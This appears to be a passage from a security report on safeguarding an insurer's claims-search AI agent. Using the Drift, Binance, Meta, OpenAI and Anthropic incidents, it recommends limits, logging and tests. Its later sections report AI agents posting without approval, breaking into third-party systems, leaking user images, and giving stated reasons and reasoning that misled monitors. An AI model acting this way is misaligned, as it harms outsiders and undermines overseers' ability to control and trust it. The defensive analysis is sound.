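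*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August. They then searched the exports for passwords and keys to other systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

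The thieves deleted the query jobs they had run, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still investigate. This supports keeping the insurer's log where someone with the agent's credential can't alter it.

The thieves also read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. They could reach only the accounts that users had connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company. This limit reduced the damage even though the thieves had valid tokens and nobody had yet noticed them.

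Access tokens that expired after eight hours would have been useless by August, but the thieves had refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A short expiry time therefore protects the insurer only if its authorisation server stops renewing access when the case closes. The law firm also passes on advice from the identity company Okta to restrict the network addresses that can use a token and to make the sender prove that it holds a matching secret key, so that a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

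### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, after using one of its own AI tools to reach the right computers. They stole money instead of personal records, but the insurer faces the same risk of an intruder working from an employee's computer. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, and Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, give this sequence from Binance's report:

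- *June.* An engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and the credentials, but the intruders had learned who worked on the team.
- *September.* A second engineer downloaded malicious software during a fake job interview.
- *20 October.* The intruders used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. One of these held a token for deploying software.
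- *29 October.* The intruders used that token from the other developer's computer and began the transfers. The first ones took four minutes, and the last came nearly four hours after the attack began.

Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

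Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", or writing software by instructing an AI model, because the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues that the attackers needed no AI model for any step and that only their use of the victim's AI tool was new. The other steps were familiar, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission.

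Segal's account fits the published facts better. An engineer looking for ordinary software could have downloaded the same tampered tool. The internal AI tool played a part on 20 October, but neither Reuters nor Muncaster describes what it could do, so it is unclear whether an ordinary remote-support program would have served the intruders just as well. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Constantin also mentions experts' warnings that such groups may use AI themselves, but that is a separate question from whether the victim's tool had too much access.

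### A stolen credential at the insurer

The Drift and Binance thefts suggest two ways to use the insurer's agent without permission. A thief can copy its credential and use it elsewhere, or take over an investigator's computer and work from there. The damage from a copied credential depends heavily on the kind of permission behind it.

| | Standing service account | Eight-hour grant for one case |
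|---|---|---|
| Claimants within reach | 2,000,000 | 40,000, but invoices for only about 3,000 unless a person approves more |
| Kinds of record | Whatever any team needs, possibly including medical notes | Physiotherapy claims and invoices, without diagnoses |
| How long the thief can use it | Until somebody replaces the key, which took 12 days from first known use at Drift | Up to eight hours |
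| Stolen in June, used in August | Still works | Has expired |
| Name in the log | The agent's | The investigator's and the agent's, with the case number |

An intruder on the investigator's computer is harder to stop, because the requests come from the expected place and the server will issue new tokens for new cases.

| Safeguard | Credential copied elsewhere | Investigator's computer taken over |
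|---|---|---|
| The committee's authorisation | Nothing by itself | Limits new cases to approved purposes |
| Short expiry and a check on the sender | Prevents later use, or use from another computer | Nothing |
| Task-scoped grant and mandatory rules | Limits | Limits |
| Written reasons | Nothing, because the case already has one | Nothing, because the intruder can write one |
| The fixed rule, with a person for exceptions | Limits | Limits |
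| Limit on people | Limits | Limits, if the ledger adds up the investigator's cases |
| Labels and network limits on the runtime | Nothing, because the thief bypasses the runtime | Nothing, because the answers appear on the investigator's screen |
| Log and supervision | Detects, especially if the address is unfamiliar | Detects, but probably late |

Binance's intruders had nine days between taking over the developers' computers and stealing the money. If each case at the insurer had a fresh limit of 3,300 claimants, an intruder who opened one case a day for nine days could reach 29,700. The fixed rule works against an impostor because it checks the bills rather than the identity of the person asking. Only about 3,000 claimants have matching bills, so the intruder can open only those claimants' invoices.

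A weekly review would be too slow to stop this, so the insurer also needs automatic alerts and a limit on how often the agent can query the data. If the enforcement point allowed each case one query every 17 seconds, an intruder could make about 1,700 queries in eight hours. That leaves time for someone to respond to an alert before the intruder has opened all 3,000 claimants' invoices.

All these limits depend on a working enforcement point. The stolen token at Binance let its holder deploy software, and an intruder with a similar token at the insurer could replace the enforcement point with a version that allows everything. The insurer should keep such tokens off employees' computers and require two people to approve any change to the enforcement point or its rules. But Binance's intruders controlled the computers of two developers on the same team, so the second approver should work in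 another department, on a computer that the company's AI tools can't reach.

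## Testing the safeguards against insiders and against the agent itself

The insurer's employees and managers already have valid access to the agent, so they can misuse it without a stolen token or a planted instruction. The agent can also go beyond its task when nobody intends harm.

### An employee asks about a neighbour

Suppose an investigator is curious about a neighbour who has just come home from hospital. A search for the neighbour's name would need a written reason, so the investigator opens a physiotherapy case and asks, "Did any clinic bill twice for home visits in this village in March?" The agent groups the village's March claims by claimant, date and treatment, which is an approved type of query. But the neighbour is the only person in the village who had home visits, so even the answer "nine visits, none billed twice" reveals how often a therapist came.

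This query passes most of the safeguards as a normal billing question. The credential is valid, the purpose is approved, and the neighbour is one of the 40,000 claimants the grant covers. A check for names in the query finds none.

The enforcement point can still catch the lookup because the result contains only one person. The query then moves to the person-linked tier, where the fixed rule checks for a matching pair of bills. Only 3,000 of the 40,000 claimants (7.5%) have such a pair. If the neighbour isn't one of them, the investigator has to write a reason and a trained approver has to accept it.

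The investigator then has to lie or give up. A plausible lie may get past an approver who spends two minutes on each request, but it leaves a false statement under the investigator's name. The supervisor is also more likely to read the query, because the suggested sample includes a much larger share of these queries than of routine ones. An employee who could lose their job over this may decide not to make the request.

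An investigator who asks an indirect question can also claim that the question was about clinics and the agent chose whom to look up. To test that claim, the supervisor needs the exact text of the investigator's messages and the agent's query. A follow-up such as "What about the patient on Mill Lane?" would be hard to explain, but a single question might remain ambiguous. Software could also flag cases in which an employee and a claimant share a street or surname. That check uses employees' home addresses, so the supervisor should see only the matches.

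None of these safeguards help if the investigator can open the neighbour's file in the ordinary claims software without giving a reason. The insurer should require the same reasons and logs there, or a curious employee will use that software instead of the agent.

### A lawful purpose that quietly widens

The European Court of Human Rights designed its safeguards, including independent approval, mainly to restrain the organisation that runs the searches. Management at the insurer could gradually change the agent's purpose, without announcing a new one, by adding a little to the authorisation at each 90-day renewal.

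| Renewal | Change | Stated reason | Claimants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | None (the original authorisation, for physiotherapy sessions billed twice in the northern region) | Recovering duplicate payments | 40,000 |
| April | Adds the neighbouring region | Some clinics bill in both regions | 75,000 |
| July | Replaces "billed twice" with "unusual billing" | Some clinics split one session into two treatments | 75,000 |
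| October | Adds each claimant's total number of sessions | The agent needs to know what is usual | 75,000 |
| January | Sends the results to the pricing team as well | Better forecasts of costs | 75,000 |

Each change has a business reason, and the people who ask for it may be sincere. But after a year, the pricing team gets a regular list of the claimants who need the most treatment. Management could use this list to push out expensive customers. The GDPR forbids a company to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but a lawyer who considers only the latest change may find it compatible with the previous version.

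Limits on the number of people would not reveal the problem, because the number stops rising in April and the later changes affect what the agent looks for and who receives the results. Sampling queries would not reveal it either if the supervisor checks them only against the current authorisation, because they would all pass. The supervisor should also compare the sample with the original authorisation, and the committee should see the original wording beside every proposed change. Any new recipient or new use of the results should need a new application.

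Internal approval is weak here because management appoints the committee. If a majority can outvote the outside member, that member's objection may be recorded without changing the decision. The insurer could require the outside member's consent to any change of purpose and appoint the member for a fixed term, so that management cannot quickly replace someone who refuses.

The insurer's own logs are also weak evidence, because management decides what they record and would not need to alter them if every query was authorised.

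Checks from outside the company are more dependable. The insurer can publish the agent's purposes, the data stores it searches and who receives its results, with the date of every change. Patients' groups and regulators can then notice when a purpose becomes broader, for example when "billed twice" is changed to "unusual billing". Management could publish a false list, but an employee who knew it was false could report it to the data protection authority, which can demand the insurer's records.

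| Safeguard | Employee looks up a neighbour | Management widens the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's authorisation | Nothing, because the question fits the purpose | Prevents, if the outside member can refuse |
| Task-scoped grant and mandatory rules | Limits the answer to physiotherapy, without a diagnosis | Nothing, because management can have both changed |
| Written reasons | Limits, because a false reason can cost the employee a job | Nothing, because the wider purpose supplies the reason |
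| The fixed rule, with a person for exceptions | Prevents, unless the neighbour has matching bills or the approver accepts a lie | Nothing, once the committee approves a wider rule |
| Limit on people per case | Nothing, because the lookup adds one person | Limits, until the committee raises it |
| Labels and network limits | Nothing, because the answer appears on the investigator's screen | Limits, until someone adds the pricing team to the permitted readers |
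| Log and supervision | Detects, if the supervisor reads the query | Detects, if the supervisor uses the original authorisation |
| Notices and complaints | Detects, if the neighbour questions the entry | Detects, if the notice gives the real purpose |

### Three companies whose agents overreached

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could open sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the time as over two hours.

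Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had misused user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. Landymore does not explain how Meta noticed the exposure.

Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have checked it. That is true of the technical change, but the agent had also posted to a forum without permission. Limiting what the agent could read would not have prevented the harm, which came from a person acting on bad advice. The insurer should let its agent reply only to the person who asked, and should require a second person to approve any permission change, whether a person or an agent suggested it.

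On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to outside services. Most of the data did not come from users, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). But in 53 instances, agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the images came from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI had most of the images removed and was still working to remove the rest.

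The disclosure came out of a review that OpenAI began after announcing on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. Staff were working backwards through the agents' activity month by month, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. The public learned of the images 66 days after the announcement. OpenAI would not say when the agents had posted them, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, so outsiders cannot work out how long the images went unnoticed.

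In the same story, Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI discovered only in August that its agents had entered the Australian government portal in June. An organisation that keeps detailed logs can still learn of an incident weeks later if nobody reads them.

OpenAI also could not tell the affected users, because it had separated the images from their accounts before using them. It said it could not reconnect them, according to *ChatGPT用戶圖片為何外流？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. Removing identities protects people while the data stay inside the company, but it can make notification impossible after a leak. If the insurer gives its agent records without names, it should keep the list that links them to claimants, encrypted and under the supervisor's control.

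In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during security tests. In each test, the model was told to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What it reached |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database |
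| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's user data, which it downloaded in bulk, and records, which it deleted |
| An internal research model | Accounts belonging to unrelated third parties |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties |

Anthropic found the first three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and disclosed them on 30 July. It found the fourth in August, while gathering records for METR, an outside research organisation that was to investigate the incidents. The fourth had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The first review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

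Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed without finding any more cases as serious as the four. The insurer should likewise screen every case, because searching only the cases where staff believe the agent had wide access will miss those where they wrongly believe it did not.

These tests provide little evidence of how often an insurer's agent would overreach. The models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This makes the cases good examples of overreach, because the models did serious harm while trying to finish their assigned task.

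### Why an agent's stated reason is weak evidence

An analyst who writes a reason for a search usually knows whether it is true, and a supervisor can question the analyst later. An agent can answer questions too, but its stated reasons and answers may not reflect what led to its actions, even when no one has planted an instruction.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents it was investigating as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. Claude Mythos 5 had strong evidence that its surroundings were real but explained it away.

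Anthropic tested the stated belief by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence pointed more clearly to the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its answers to later questions were also inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

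The model's written reasoning could also mislead a checker. Anthropic found in tests that newer monitors reading this reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. These monitors caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

The insurer's reviewer could use the restart method. If the agent seems to have opened an invoice because of a matching bill, the reviewer could rerun that step on invented records without the bill. If the agent still opens the invoice, the bill probably did not lead to the search. The reviewer would need many reruns, because one may be misleading. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it carried on in most reruns.

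### Why sanctions do not deter an agent

Seeing a colleague dismissed for snooping may deter an employee, but an agent has no job or reputation to lose. Suspending an agent in one case also does not change how it behaves in the next, because the underlying model usually stays the same. Copies of one model can also repeat a mistake, as when four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company.

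A vendor can change how a model behaves through training. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found in a separate test that more alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developers want, reduced biased reasoning. But 30% is still far too high for an insurer to rely on these models, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour elsewhere.

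The insurer can still penalise people, but only for what they control. An investigator who ignores an alert or asks for needlessly broad access deserves a penalty. Punishing the investigator for an unexpected query the agent wrote would do little to prevent more of them.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent's judgement

Having to record their reasons and facing penalties does much to restrain analysts. An agent has to be restrained more by limits that hold whatever it writes and whatever goal it pursues.

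| Safeguard | Agent reads too much | Agent sends records out | Agent gives wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's authorisation | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself | Nothing |
| Task-scoped grant and mandatory rules | Prevents reading outside the grant | Limits what it can send | Nothing |
| A reason written by the agent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The fixed rule, with a person for exceptions | Limits which invoices it can open | Limits what it can send | Nothing |
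| Limit on people per case | Limits | Limits | Nothing |
| Labels and network limits | Nothing | Prevents, if they cover every route | Limits who receives the advice |
| A second person for permission changes | Prevents the agent from widening its own access | Prevents the agent from opening a new route | Limits, if that person checks the advice |
| Log and supervision | Detects | Detects | Detects, often after someone has acted |

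With these limits, the agent could not open psychiatric notes to look for duplicate bills, however good its reason seemed. It could still open more physiotherapy invoices than it needed, or wrongly accuse a clinic.

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its staff thought the limit existed, and the models' instructions said it did, but the network did not enforce it. The insurer should therefore test whether its own limits are enforced. Every morning, ordinary software could try to reach an outside address from the agent's runtime and use the agent's credential to request a psychiatric note. If either attempt succeeds, the agent should stay off until somebody fixes the fault.

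A single mistake should not disable every limit. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes the lesson that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. At the insurer, for example, the person who manages the firewall should not also be able to change the enforcement point's rules.

Monitoring is still needed to catch overreach within the limits, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models are becoming harder to monitor.

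Clear instructions also help, although they are not a hard limit. None of Anthropic's test instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack on the real company was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The insurer should tell its agent what the grant covers. This should at least reduce the number of requests the enforcement point has to refuse.

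The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The insurer can run a similar test with invented claimants by asking about a duplicate bill whose second invoice the agent's grant doesn't cover. The agent should report that it cannot finish. If it keeps trying to reach the invoice another way, the insurer should not let it search real claims.
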